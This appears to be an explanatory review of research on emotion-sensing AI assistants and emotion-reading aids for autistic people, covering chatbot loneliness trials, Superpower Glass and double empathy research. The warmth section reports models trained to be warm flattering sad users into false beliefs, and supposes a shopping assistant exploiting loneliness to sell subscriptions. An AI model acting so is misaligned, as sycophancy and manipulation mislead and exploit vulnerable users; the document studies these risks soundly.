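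On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised slightly less with other people. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes. The comparisons between groups are more reliable. After adjustment for time spent, people who used either voice ended up less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. People assigned personal topics were lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent. All these differences were small, at 0.03 or 0.04 on a four-point loneliness scale and between 0.06 and 0.11 on a five-point dependence scale.

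People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less, depended on it more and showed more signs of compulsive use. The advantages of voice also disappeared with heavy use. Because participants decided how long to talk beyond the minimum, this doesn't establish that talking longer caused the harm. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason.

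Exploratory analyses by Fang and colleagues suggest that some participants were more vulnerable than others. Those who became attached to people more easily, and those who avoided their own emotions, were lonelier at the end. Those who had used companion apps before, or who trusted the chatbot more, were more dependent on it. The average participant was at little risk, since mean use was about five minutes a day and mean dependence after the first week was 1.45 out of 5.

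The trial compared different voices and conversation topics, but it did not compare assistants with and without emotion inference. The engaging voice was more expressive and more responsive than the neutral one, so any difference in their effects could come from warmth, adaptation or both.

In two experiments by Shi and colleagues, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their choice, for a five-minute text chat and told them which it was. The AI was GPT‑4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second. Participants rated the AI's support as better than a person's only if they had chosen AI. But people who talked to an AI became more willing to choose one next time, including those who had wanted a person.

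The same paper reanalysed the 28-day trial and found that daily use shifted people's preferences from other people towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. This suggests that a short-term benefit can change where people look for help next time. It doesn't show that they lost friends, and someone with nobody to talk to may be better off talking to an AI than to no one.

We know less about lasting effects on mental health. Quan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term improvements in depressive and anxiety symptoms but no significant long-term effect. Most of those trials didn't follow participants beyond eight weeks, so they may have missed a longer-lasting benefit.

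### Warmth and accuracy

An assistant can also be warm without trying to infer how each user feels. Developers often treat warmth as a matter of style that doesn't affect whether the assistant's answers are right. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested that assumption on five models, including GPT‑4o and two versions of Llama.

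The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT‑4o rewrite each one in a warmer style while keeping the facts the same. They then trained the five models further on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions gave wrong answers more often in all four areas. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the warm versions' rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average.

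In one example from an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a user asked whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat. A Llama model trained to be warm replied that it was "so glad" the user had asked and that many products can contain hidden meat.

The researchers also added personal remarks or wrong beliefs to the questions. This changed the gap between the warm and original versions:

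| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness had the largest effect of any emotion, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. In one example, a user who feels down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathizes and agrees.

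Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model scored lower on one, so the training hadn't generally damaged their abilities. The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length barely changed the result. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, also tended to increase errors, though less consistently.

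The problem may be smaller in everyday use than in the experiment, because people may not often combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question in one message. It may also be larger, because the experiment's questions had clear answers and many requests for personal advice don't. The models date from 2024, and companies may balance warmth and accuracy better in their own training than the experiment did. Even so, a developer can't assume that a warmer tone leaves the content of an answer unchanged.

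### How a correct reading can still do harm

In the flat-Earth example, the user says they feel down, and the warm model responds to that stated mood. A more accurate emotion detector would therefore not fix the model's error, and might make such errors more common by detecting sadness in messages that don't mention it.

An assistant that recognises an emotion also needs to know how to respond to it. Confusion, for example, can be useful. D'Mello and colleagues describe two experiments, with 63 and 76 learners, in which animated characters contradicted each other about flawed scientific studies. Learners who were confused by the contradictions did substantially better on later tests, apparently because they had to work out who was right. A tutor that detected their confusion and immediately explained the answer might have removed that benefit. Similarly, a student may be bored because a task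 is too easy or too hard. Some tutors respond to boredom by explaining why the material matters, but in one study this made maths seem less valuable to struggling students, because they felt threatened.

Users can come to depend on an assistant because it comforts them effectively. Suppose a man argues with his sister, and an assistant correctly infers that he is hurt and calms him down. He feels better that evening but may also feel less need to call her. This hardly matters if it happens once, but if he turns to the assistant after every argument, he may get less practice at resolving them. Shi and colleagues' findings are consistent with this, although their study measured whom people would prefer to talk to and didn't observe their relationships.

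An assistant could also use a user's low mood to persuade them. A shopping assistant that detects loneliness could wait for that moment to offer a subscription, and more accurate readings would help it time the offer. The experiments above did not test how well this would work. Brun and colleagues found that sensitivity to emotion raised trust without improving the service, which gives some reason for concern because a customer with unearned trust is easier to sell to. They acknowledge that people could regard emotional AI in customer service as manipulative, and recommend letting users opt in.

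### Does the harm come from what developers optimise for?

Supporters of emotion inference can reply that it doesn't cause these problems. A doctor who notices that a patient is frightened can explain the treatment more carefully or sell them an unnecessary scan, depending on the doctor's aim. By the same reasoning, an assistant that flatters sad users does so because its developer rewarded it for users' approval or time spent, and a developer who rewarded accurate answers and users' long-term wellbeing would get a better assistant from the same inferences about emotion.

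Good evidence supports part of this reply. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm made them less accurate, while training them to be cold on the same conversations did not, so the effect depends on what a model learns to do. They also point to research in which training models on people's preferences made answers less accurate even though they seemed more helpful. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's personality in 2025 because of concerns about sycophancy.

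But the warmth experiment also shows that models can become less accurate without bad incentives. Nobody rewarded the warm models for keeping users talking or winning their approval. The researchers trained them only to imitate friendly replies, and had told GPT‑4o to preserve the facts when it wrote those replies, but errors still increased. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and that models learn the two habits together. A developer with no commercial motive could therefore accidentally build an assistant that flatters sad users.

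Making an assistant less emotional is not a reliable solution. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the neutral voice had instructions to behave more professionally, but among heavy users it was associated with less socialising and more compulsive use than text. Heavy users who discussed non-personal topics also became more dependent than those who chose their own topics.

As the reply says, harm doesn't follow inevitably from reading emotions, but the remedy is harder than the reply suggests. Developers have to train explicitly for accuracy and lasting benefit, and check that they have achieved them. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but they consider it an open question whether either approach would preserve both qualities. Developers can at least test for the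 problem easily, by asking an assistant the same factual question with and without a sentence about feeling sad and checking that the facts in the two answers match, even if the tone differs.

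## What have trials of emotion-reading aids for autistic people shown?

With practice, autistic people get better at naming standard facial expressions, but there is much less evidence that this makes their everyday social lives easier. The best-known aid, a pair of smart glasses that labels other people's expressions, did not clearly improve even their ability to name expressions.

Most of these aids read other people's emotions for an autistic user, rather than the user's own. But their trials have tested emotion inference in autistic people's homes and measured the results, which few studies of assistants have done. A smaller group of devices tries to detect the wearer's own distress, usually so that someone else can act on it.

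### How Superpower Glass worked

A team at Stanford University built Superpower Glass for Google Glass, a headset with an outward-facing camera and a small display at the edge of the wearer's vision. An autistic child wore the headset while playing or talking with a relative. *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool* (Daniels, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) describes how the camera sent video to a phone, where software looked for a face and sorted its expression into one of eight categories: happy, sad, angry, scared, surprised, disgusted, calm, or "meh", a child-friendly name for contempt. The child then saw a matching emoticon, heard a voice name the emotion, or both. The categories follow Ekman's account of universal expressions, which other psychologists dispute.

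The developers trained the classifier mostly on public collections of labelled expressions, then spent about five minutes adjusting it to each family member. Wall describes one adjustment in *Upgraded Google Glass Helps Autistic Kids "See" Emotions* (2020). The software stored a person's neutral face and looked for departures from it, so that it would not keep classifying a grandfather with a permanently furrowed brow as angry. A green box also lit up in the display whenever the camera found a face, whatever its expression.

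Families could choose from three activities. In "Capture the Smile", the glasses prompted the child to find a particular expression, and the child tried to provoke it, for instance by telling a joke. In free play, the glasses labelled whatever expressions they detected. "Guess the Emotion" didn't use the emotion classifier. A parent acted out an emotion, the child guessed it, and the parent recorded the answer on the phone.

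Wall explains the purpose of the glasses with the example of a boy called Jimmy, who is putting the cutlery back in its drawer while his mother hurries to get dinner on the table. He carries on even when she shouts. With the glasses, he would see an angry emoji and might stop to ask her what was wrong. Wall expected children to learn from such moments within about six weeks and then stop wearing the glasses.

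### The 2018 pilot

Daniels and colleagues enrolled 24 families and analysed 14. Five families withdrew before using the glasses at home or couldn't continue, and the researchers excluded another five for using them less than three times a week. The excluded children had an average IQ of about 75, compared with 95 among those who remained, so the results may not apply to autistic children with lower IQs.

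The children seemed to improve a great deal. Parents completed the Social Responsiveness Scale, a questionnaire on which higher scores mean more social difficulty, and the average fell from 80.1 to 72.9. Eleven children were also tested on naming 40 expressions that a researcher acted out, and their average rose from 28 correct answers to 38. Twelve of the 14 families said their child made more eye contact even without the glasses.

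The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much the children would have improved anyway. The test closely resembled "Guess the Emotion", which the children had been practising at home, and the researcher who gave it knew what the team hoped to find. Parents may also have noticed progress because they expected it. There is some reason to suspect this, since the largest fall on the questionnaire, 11 points, was in the section on "autistic mannerisms", which the glasses gave no feedback about. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge a possible placebo effect among parents and describe none of their results as conclusive.

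In interviews, six of the 14 parents said they had exaggerated their expressions because of problems with the software's accuracy, and 10 of the 14 children said they noticed its mistakes. A parent who widens their eyes until the phone registers "surprised" is showing the child an exaggerated expression that classmates won't make. The children who noticed mistakes could presumably read some of those faces without help, or they wouldn't have known the label was wrong.

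### The 2019 randomised trial

The Stanford team next ran a randomised trial, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2019, with 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12. All were already receiving applied behaviour analysis, an intensive therapy that teaches and reinforces chosen behaviours. For six weeks, 40 of them also used the glasses, and the other 31 had therapy alone.

The researchers chose four main measures. Testing several makes it more likely that one will look like a success by chance, so they lowered the usual threshold for statistical significance from P = .05 to P = .0125.

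| Measure | What it records | Whose answers it uses | Result after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vineland socialisation scale | Everyday social functioning | Parents' | 4.58 points in favour of the glasses, P = .005 |
| Social Responsiveness Scale | Social difficulties | Parents' or other carers' | Favoured the glasses, not significant |
| NEPSY-II affect recognition | Recognising expressions in photographs of children | The child's | Favoured the glasses, not significant |
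| Emotion Guessing Game | Naming expressions that a researcher acts out | The child's | Favoured the glasses, not significant |

A coordinator who did not know which group each child was in collected all the scores. This helped protect the two tests that the children took themselves from bias, but it couldn't protect the Vineland result in the same way, because the parents who supplied the information knew whether their child had the glasses. In Furfaro (2019), *Tech firm's 'Superpower Glass' for autism not so super, experts say*, the neuroscientist Rebecca Jones points out that seeing a child wear the glasses could change how parents perceive the child's behaviour. Her own research had found that taking part in a study influences parents' answers even when their children receive no treatment. The control group had no sham device to even out parents' expectations.

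Wall's article reports that the glasses help children recognize emotions better. The pilot's before-and-after scores support this, but the trial's two direct tests do not establish it. The trial may have been too small to detect a real improvement, since the researchers later calculated that it needed about twice the statistical power.

Families used the glasses on an average of 12 of the 24 requested days. Furfaro reports that 35 of the 71 participants dropped out, 19 before the treatment phase ended and another 16 before follow-up ended. The psychiatrist Jonathan Green took this as a hint that users may not like the technology. Families did not report problems with the emotion labels, although the researchers measured the classifier's accuracy at 72%.

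Six weeks after the children stopped using the glasses, their Vineland gain had shrunk and was no longer significant. Their scores on the Emotion Guessing Game and the Social Responsiveness Scale were better than at the start, but repeating a test can itself improve scores, and there was no untreated group for comparison because the control families had by then been offered the glasses too.

According to Syfrah (2018), a website that republishes registry entries, the researchers submitted the trial's registration in June 2018, two months after the last appointment. Registering a trial in advance lets readers check that researchers haven't chosen their measures after seeing the results. The entry lists three primary outcomes, while the published paper has four because it counts the photograph test, a secondary outcome in the entry, as primary. The Vineland result would pass the stricter threshold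 with three primary outcomes or four. The entry also lists the Brief Observation of Social Communication Change, in which an assessor scores a child's behaviour in a live interaction. Daniels and colleagues had proposed this measure to counter the effect of parents' expectations, but the paper doesn't include it among the trial's primary or secondary outcomes.

### What the 4.58 points measure

Some later accounts treat 4.58 points as the improvement among children who used the glasses. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence-supported therapeutic interventions for autism spectrum disorder* (Kuca, Stencel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the treated group gained 4.58 points and the control group 1.05. If so, the glasses would account for only about 3.5 points of the treated group's gain.

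The trial paper's statistical model shows that this is a misreading. Leaving out the terms for differences between individual children and for random error, the model was:

score = starting level + *a* × weeks + *b* × group + *c* × (weeks × group)

Here "group" is 1 for children with the glasses and 0 for the others. *a* is the change in scores over time without the glasses, *b* is any difference between the groups at the start, and *c* is the extra change among children who had the glasses. The researchers tested *c* for significance, and the 4.58 points are their estimate of it over the treatment period. They call it the "treatment impact" and report it beside a "learning effect" of −1.56 points, which appears to be the change in the control group. If so, the control group's scores fell by about 1.6 points while the treated group's rose by about 3.0.

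The confusion is easy to make because the paper's abstract calls 4.58 an "average gain." Kuca and colleagues' entry for the trial also wrongly lists 15 girls in the control group, when the whole trial had only eight.

The Vineland scale has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the difference is about 0.3 standard deviations, a modest and uncertain effect. The paper labels the 1.62 beside the estimate a standard deviation, but the reported P value makes sense only if it is a standard error. In that case, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 7.8 points, and this range doesn't account for parents' expectations.

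### What became of the product

Wall had founded a company, Cognoa, which obtained an exclusive licence to the glasses. MobiHealthNews' *Stanford Medicine licenses Google Glass-based autism tech to Cognoa* reports that the company planned to sell a glasses-based treatment worldwide. In February 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration gave the glasses "breakthrough" status, which speeds up its review but isn't approval. Green told Furfaro that the trial was "basically science's use as a marketing exercise".

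If the glasses worked, the developers still didn't know how. Wall's article offers three possibilities: the emotion labels taught children to read expressions, the green box drew their attention to faces, or the games simply got families to spend more time together. The trial couldn't separate these effects. Families had spent about 40% of their sessions on "Guess the Emotion", so a good part of the treatment involved no emotion inference by the software.

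The team did start a suitable experiment. Stanford University's *Investigation of Mechanisms of Action in Superpower Glass* describes a trial that randomly assigned children to one of two versions of the software, one aimed at engagement with faces and the other at recognising emotions. If both groups had improved equally, the emotion labels would have looked unnecessary. The researchers ended the trial early because of COVID-19, after enrolling 20 participants.

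Google stopped selling the headset in March 2023 and ended support that September, according to its *Glass Enterprise Edition Announcement FAQ* (2023). The project could have continued, because the developers had designed the software to run on other smart glasses. But Cognoa now describes itself as a developer of tools for evaluating children with neurodevelopmental conditions, and its authorised product, Canvas Dx, helps clinicians diagnose autism. Superpower Glass seems never to have become the prescribed therapy that Wall had planned.

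### Training with standardised faces

Adults can also practise recognising expressions without a wearable device. *Assessing the effectiveness of multi-session online emotion recognition training in autistic adults* (Reed, Bastiani and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and better-controlled experiment than the Superpower Glass trial. The researchers randomly assigned 184 adults to either emotion training (94) or a sham version (90). All of them identified as autistic, though fewer than half reported a formal diagnosis.

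In each of four sessions over two weeks, the training group saw a face for one second and chose one of six emotions. If they were wrong, they tried again until they got it right. The sham group did the same with coloured rectangles. Before and after the training, everyone took a harder test of 48 images, each shown for 150 milliseconds. The images showed a computer-generated face, made by averaging photographs of 12 people, with expressions that ranged from barely visible to full strength.

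The training group's estimated accuracy rose from 67% to 81%, or about seven more correct answers, while the sham group's rose from 67% to 69%, or about one more. Part of the improvement carried over to a second face, on which the training group scored 78% and the sham group 72%. Two weeks later, the training group still scored higher on the original face, at 79% to 71%.

This is good evidence that the training improves performance on tests of this kind. The sham group practised on rectangles, so the improvement may have come from seeing the face repeatedly rather than from the feedback. Reed and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that the cause would hardly matter if people benefited in daily life.

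The training had no clear effect on a ten-item measure of social skills, either immediately or two weeks later. At the follow-up, participants rated how much more frequent their social interactions had become, on a scale from 0 to 100. The trained group averaged 38 and the sham group 28. The trained group also rated their improvement in recognising emotions higher, at 47 compared with 33. These are small signs of a wider benefit, but the trained group may have expected to improve more because they practised on faces, while the sham group practised on rectangles. Reed and colleagues note that most earlier studies also found no improvement in social skills after such training.

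### What the reviews add

Training with many kinds of technology seems to improve emotion-recognition scores. *Information Technology-Based Intervention on the Socio-Emotional Competence of Individuals with Autism* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 emotion-recognition results from interventions that included games, virtual reality and robots, and found an average effect of 0.805 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the average person who had the training would do better than about 79% of those who hadn't.

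The results behind that average varied widely, from no effect to more than two standard deviations, and eight of the 20 were not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues estimate that 78% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so a typical user shouldn't expect the average benefit. They also found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published, so the true average is probably lower than 0.805.

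Kuca and colleagues looked for studies of AI-based interventions in autistic people of any age and found 14 that met their criteria. None included adults. Most of the samples had fewer than 20 people, and boys outnumbered girls in nearly all of them. The reviewers also excluded people without a clinical diagnosis, a group that includes many of the adults in Reed and colleagues' experiment. They conclude that AI is "highly promising" for autism therapy, but studies of children and teenagers, with a median of seven hours of use, provide little evidence about whether an assistant at work would help an autistic adult.

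### Wearables that warn of distress

Some autistic people cannot easily tell anyone that they are becoming distressed, because they speak little or not at all, or because they don't recognise the feeling in time. A sensor that detected the distress could let a carer turn down the noise or offer a break. Several research groups have worked on this idea. Matthew Goodwin's group in the United States, for example, has studied whether signals from a wristband can predict aggression in autistic young people.

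Besides detecting a rise in pulse or sweating, such a device must warn carers early enough for them to act, and be right often enough that they don't start ignoring it. Suppose a child becomes overwhelmed in 20 of every 1,000 ten-minute periods. A device that predicts 16 of those episodes and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other periods would produce 65 alerts, 49 of them false. The numbers are invented, but the same problem affects any attempt to predict something uncommon. Even a correct alert is useful only if the carer's response helps.

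Kuca and colleagues describe one study that did test a response to children's stress. In 2022 Lingling Deng's team tried a system for managing sensory stress in classrooms with autistic children about four years old. The children wore an Apple Watch and a skin-conductance sensor, while other sensors monitored the surroundings. The software estimated the risk of sensory overload and recommended changes to the activity or the room. Each child had one 30-minute session without the system and two with it. The children's scores for behaviour problems improved significantly with the system.

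The result is encouraging, but the comparison group consisted of children who were not autistic, and no autistic children had the three sessions without the system. The children may have become used to the situation, or the teachers may have paid them closer attention once they had a new tool. A stronger test would send teachers a random selection of the alerts, withhold the rest, and compare what happened next.

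SafeSignals, a system from Qatar University, monitors heart rate, sweating and movement and alerts parents or teachers to rising stress (Varghese, 2026, *QU team develops AI device to detect distress in autistic kids*). Its lead researcher, John-John Cabibihan, describes pilot sessions in which a robot gently re-engaged children when their stress spiked. The article calls the system accurate but gives no accuracy figure, number of children or comparison group. The team has a patent and is already seeking commercial partners.

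These devices are more like an emotion-sensing assistant than Superpower Glass is, because they infer the wearer's own state. Excitement or exercise can also raise a pulse, so a false alarm could lead a teacher to remove a child from a game the child was enjoying. A child who speaks little may be unable to object.

### What counted as success

All these studies measured improvement, but often defined it as behaving or answering more like a non-autistic person. Eye contact is the clearest example. Wall's article quotes a message from a delighted parent whose son had begun looking at them during conversation, and presents it as a sign of progress. In a 2019 study that Kuca and colleagues summarise, 14 boys attended weekly sessions with a humanoid robot, and the researchers reported that the median frequency of eye contact rose from 17.5 to 41.5. The increase doesn't show whether the boys understood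 people better or felt more comfortable with them. A child might look at faces more often because adults reward it, while finding conversation harder.

The Social Responsiveness Scale has a similar problem. A child's score improves if parents report fewer autistic mannerisms, so a child who has learned to mask would appear to have made progress. The scale doesn't measure the strain of masking. Reed and colleagues cite recent criticism of social skills training on these grounds, including the concern that it leaves people feeling unable to be themselves.

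In tests of emotion recognition, the correct answer was usually the emotion that an actor, a parent or a computer-generated face was supposed to show, as with many of the labels used to train classifiers. A high score shows that a person has learned to match expressions to their intended emotions, but not that they can tell what a colleague feels when smiling politely through a dull meeting. Connie Kasari, a psychologist who studies autism, told Furfaro that most autistic children can recognise emotions but have difficulty using the context to work out what to do about them. If she is right, a device that displays the word "angry" helps with something most of these children can already do.

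In these trials, the autistic person also had to do most of the adapting. In Wall's example, Jimmy learns from the glasses that his mother is angry, but she gets no indication that he may be putting the cutlery away because the mess bothers him. Reed and colleagues acknowledge the double empathy problem and plan a wider set of tools to encourage understanding in both directions.

Success can be just as ambiguous for devices that detect distress. If a teacher responds to an alert by making the room quieter, the child may feel better and behave more calmly. But behaviour scores might also improve if the teacher insists that the child sit still, even if the child remains just as distressed. Researchers would need evidence of how the child feels, which is hard to get from the children these devices would help most.

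### Do autistic people want these skills?

This training can still be worth offering, because an autistic person may have good reasons for wanting to read non-autistic expressions, for instance to notice when a manager is losing patience or a date has lost interest. Reading them is useful even though non-autistic people fail to understand autistic expressions. In the pilot, all 14 children said they enjoyed the games, and 12 said they would want to use the glasses in social settings outside the home.

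Adults have expressed some interest too. Reed and colleagues asked participants whether emotion recognition training would be useful for autistic people. The trained group gave it an average of 69 out of 100, and the sham group, which had practised only on colours, gave it 68, so the ratings seem to reflect support for the general idea more than experience of this particular training. The participants had also volunteered for the study, which people who dislike such training are less likely to do.

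Much of the criticism applies more strongly to training autistic people to behave differently than to helping them recognise emotions. Learning to recognise annoyance gives a person information they can use as they choose. Training them to make eye contact or produce the expected expression changes how they behave, often for other people's comfort. *EmoLand*, a game in Kuca and colleagues' review, taught autistic children aged 4 to 7 both to recognise facial expressions and to produce them. Improvement in either skill counted as success, though a child could reasonably want to learn only to recognise expressions.

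Future trials could ask participants what they want before choosing the measures. Reed and colleagues recommend outcomes that the autistic community considers useful. One participant might want to know when a friend is joking, and another to leave a noisy party before becoming overwhelmed. Researchers could then test whether the aid helped each participant achieve their goal, and whether they kept using it after the trial.

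## Do autistic and non-autistic people misread each other?

Non-autistic people seem to find it somewhat harder to read autistic people than to read each other. It is less clear that autistic people understand one another better than they understand non-autistic people. In the largest experiment so far, groups that mixed autistic and non-autistic people passed on information as well as groups made up of only one or the other. Damian Milton's double empathy thesis covers all of this, so evidence for one part can easily be mistaken for evidence for the rest.

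### Milton's argument

Milton (2012), in *On the Ontological Status of Autism*, defines the double empathy problem as a "disjuncture in reciprocity" between people with different outlooks. Milton is autistic, and the paper is a short theoretical essay with no experiments. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People understand each other by relying on shared experience and on interpretive norms, the mostly unstated rules about what a phrase or expression means and which response fits it. They work these rules out together, and no fixed list exists for anyone to learn.
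2. Autistic and non-autistic people experience the social world differently, so they bring different expectations to a conversation.
3. When they meet, each is therefore liable to misunderstand the other.
4. Non-autistic people are the majority and take their own expectations to be simply normal, so they blame the autistic person for the failure.

Suppose a manager tells an autistic employee, "It might be worth looking at those figures again." The employee takes this as a suggestion, decides the figures are fine and leaves them alone. The manager meant it as an instruction and concludes the employee is being defiant. Each has misread the other, but only the employee is likely to be criticized for it in a performance review.

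Milton also thinks that blaming a confusing exchange on the other person's disorder spares someone from doubting their own perception. *Double Empathy On Stage* (Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2026) describes a 2026 conference where he spoke about the evidence for his thesis. In one study he discussed, on misunderstandings within families, the non-autistic relatives blamed the autistic person, while the autistic participants considered how both sides had contributed.

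Milton suggests that the two groups misunderstand each other unequally, because many autistic people have to get by in non-autistic society and so know more about it than non-autistic people know about them. A non-autistic person can usually manage without understanding any autistic people, unless one is a relative or friend.

### The theory-of-mind account

Milton was arguing against the view that autistic people lack a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think, want or feel. In the best-known test of this ability, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Another doll moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith reported in 1985 that most of the autistic children they tested chose the box, apparently failing to allow for Sally's false belief.

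Many experiments followed. *Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024) cites a systematic review in which autistic people did much worse overall on theory-of-mind tasks, but also a critique that identifies numerous flaws in the research. Most of these experiments are further limited as tests of Milton's argument. If the people or characters in a task behave as non-autistic people expect, a low score shows that autistic participants have trouble reading non-autistic minds, which Milton agrees is often true.

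To tell the accounts apart, researchers have to vary who is reading whom. There is also a third possibility, that autistic people's expressions are harder for everyone to read. In their simplest forms, the three accounts make these predictions:

| Who reads whom | Autistic people lack theory of mind | Autistic expressions are hard for everyone | Mismatch causes the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic person reads non-autistic person | Badly | Well | Badly |
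| Non-autistic person reads autistic person | Well | Badly | Badly |
| Autistic person reads autistic person | Badly | Badly | Well |
| Non-autistic person reads non-autistic person | Well | Well | Well |

More than one account could be partly true, but the table shows why the double empathy problem needs three kinds of evidence. The claim that non-autistic people misread autistic people concerns only the second row, and two of the accounts predict it. The claim that autistic people understand each other better concerns the third row. To establish that mismatch is the cause, researchers need to compare all four rows.

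### How well do non-autistic people read autistic people?

In the clearest experiment on the first claim, Sheppard, Pillai and colleagues (2016, *How easy is it to read the minds of people with Autism*) secretly filmed the natural reactions of 40 boys and young men, half of them autistic, as each arrived at a testing room. The researcher told him a joke, kept him waiting while she texted, described a series of mishaps from her day, or paid him three compliments. Thirty non-autistic adults then watched silent clips of about seven seconds each and chose which of the four events had caused each reaction. None of the adults knew or guessed that some of the people filmed were autistic.

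The researchers could check the viewers' answers against what had happened, so they didn't have to rely on observers' labels. The experiment still doesn't measure feelings directly, since someone who hears a joke may not find it funny.

The researchers also corrected for guessing. For each event, they squared the viewer's number of correct answers and divided it by the product of the number of clips showing that event and the number of times the viewer chose it. If five clips show someone waiting, a viewer who answers "waiting" five times and is right four times scores 16/25, or 0.64. One who answers "waiting" ten times and is also right four times scores 16/50, or 0.32.

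Viewers did better with non-autistic people for three of the four events. The differences were large, at 0.87 standard deviations for waiting, 1.14 for compliments and 1.56 for the story of mishaps. The difference for the joke was not significant.

The common idea that autistic people show less on their faces can't explain why viewers had trouble with the waiting and the mishaps. When Sheppard and colleagues asked 20 other viewers to rate how expressive each person was, the autistic group scored lower only for the compliments. Another 20 viewers described what they saw. They mentioned thoughts and feelings slightly more often when describing autistic people, perhaps because those reactions took more effort to interpret.

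The main weakness is the small number of people in the clips. Only five autistic and five non-autistic people reacted to each event, and the statistical tests accounted for differences between viewers but not for differences between the people they watched. If two of the five autistic people who heard the compliments were unusually hard to read, the result might not hold for other autistic people. Everyone in the clips was male, and the viewers couldn't hear what they said.

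Cheang and colleagues, at Brunel University London, used longer videos with sound. Four narrators, two of them autistic, described events that had made them angry, afraid, happy or sad, as well as a neutral event. While watching, 81 adults from the general population continuously rated how strongly the narrator was feeling the emotion. The researchers then correlated these ratings with the narrator's own; a correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match.

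| Emotion | Non-autistic narrators | Autistic narrators |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Happiness | 0.87 | 0.78 |

There was no significant difference for anger, fear or the neutral event. Viewers were equally good at naming the emotions of autistic and non-autistic narrators. They reported stronger sensations in their own bodies when autistic narrators described anger or fear, though these were faint in both cases, averaging less than 1 on a scale of 0 to 10.

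Viewers followed the autistic narrators' emotions closely, only a little less closely than the non-autistic narrators', so Cheang and colleagues overstate the result when they call it "compelling evidence" that people struggle to empathise accurately with autistic people. The study used ten clips, one for each combination of five kinds of event and two kinds of narrator. The difference for happiness could therefore come from one narrator who told a happy story in an unusual way. The researchers also didn't ask whether viewers were autistic, and relied on their average score on a questionnaire about autistic traits.

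Other findings are mixed. Sheppard and colleagues describe a study by Faso, Sasson and Pinkham in which people recognised autistic adults' expressions more accurately than non-autistic adults', but rated them as more intense and less natural. An expression can evidently look odd and still be easy to interpret. The first claim is probably true on average, but the size of the difference depends on the situation, the emotion and the people involved.

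People who are hard to read may also be liked less. Alkhaldi, Sheppard and Mitchell (2019) showed non-autistic adults videos of autistic and non-autistic people reacting to a greeting. The adults gave less favourable ratings to people whose reactions earlier viewers had found harder to interpret, whether or not those people were autistic. The correlation between readability and favourability was 0.58 in one experiment and 0.63 in the other. Viewers may dislike the effort of trying to understand someone, but the researchers accept that there could be other explanations.

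### Do the two groups recognise emotions in different ways?

Milton's second premise is that autistic and non-autistic people bring different experience to an encounter. Keating, Kraaijkamp and Cook (2026), in *The Conceptualization, Experience, and Recognition of Emotion in Autism*, tested something close to this with 58 autistic and 59 non-autistic adults. Participants looked at pairs of emotional pictures and rated the similarity of the feelings each pair produced. These ratings showed how sharply each person distinguished, say, anger from sadness. Participants also defined 20 emotion words and judged the emotion in videos of actors' faces reduced to moving dots.

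After adjusting for alexithymia, Keating and colleagues found no significant difference between autistic and non-autistic people in how clearly they told their own feelings apart or how well they understood emotion words. But among non-autistic people, those who told their own feelings apart more clearly were better at recognising emotions in the moving faces, while among autistic people, those who defined emotion words more precisely did better. The researchers think autistic people may rely more on deliberate reasoning to recognise an emotion, while non-autistic people draw on what the emotion feels like to them.

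If this is right, an autistic and a non-autistic person could give the same answer for different reasons, and make different mistakes when the usual cues are missing. But the groups may differ less than they seem to. The researchers analysed each group separately, and an ability can be a significant predictor in one group and narrowly miss significance in the other even if the groups don't really differ. In another analysis, which ranked 19 possible predictors, both kinds of ability were at least tentatively important in both groups. The study also doesn't test whether either group reads its own members better, because everyone judged the same actors.

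### Do autistic people understand each other better?

Many autistic people say that they and non-autistic people misread each other. *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions* (Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson, 2023) found in a survey that autistic and non-autistic people both believed they were better at reading people in their own group. Autistic respondents rated their skill at reading autistic people at least as highly as non-autistic respondents rated theirs. These answers are good evidence of how such encounters feel, but they don't show who would be right about what another person was thinking, since people can feel at ease with someone and still misunderstand them.

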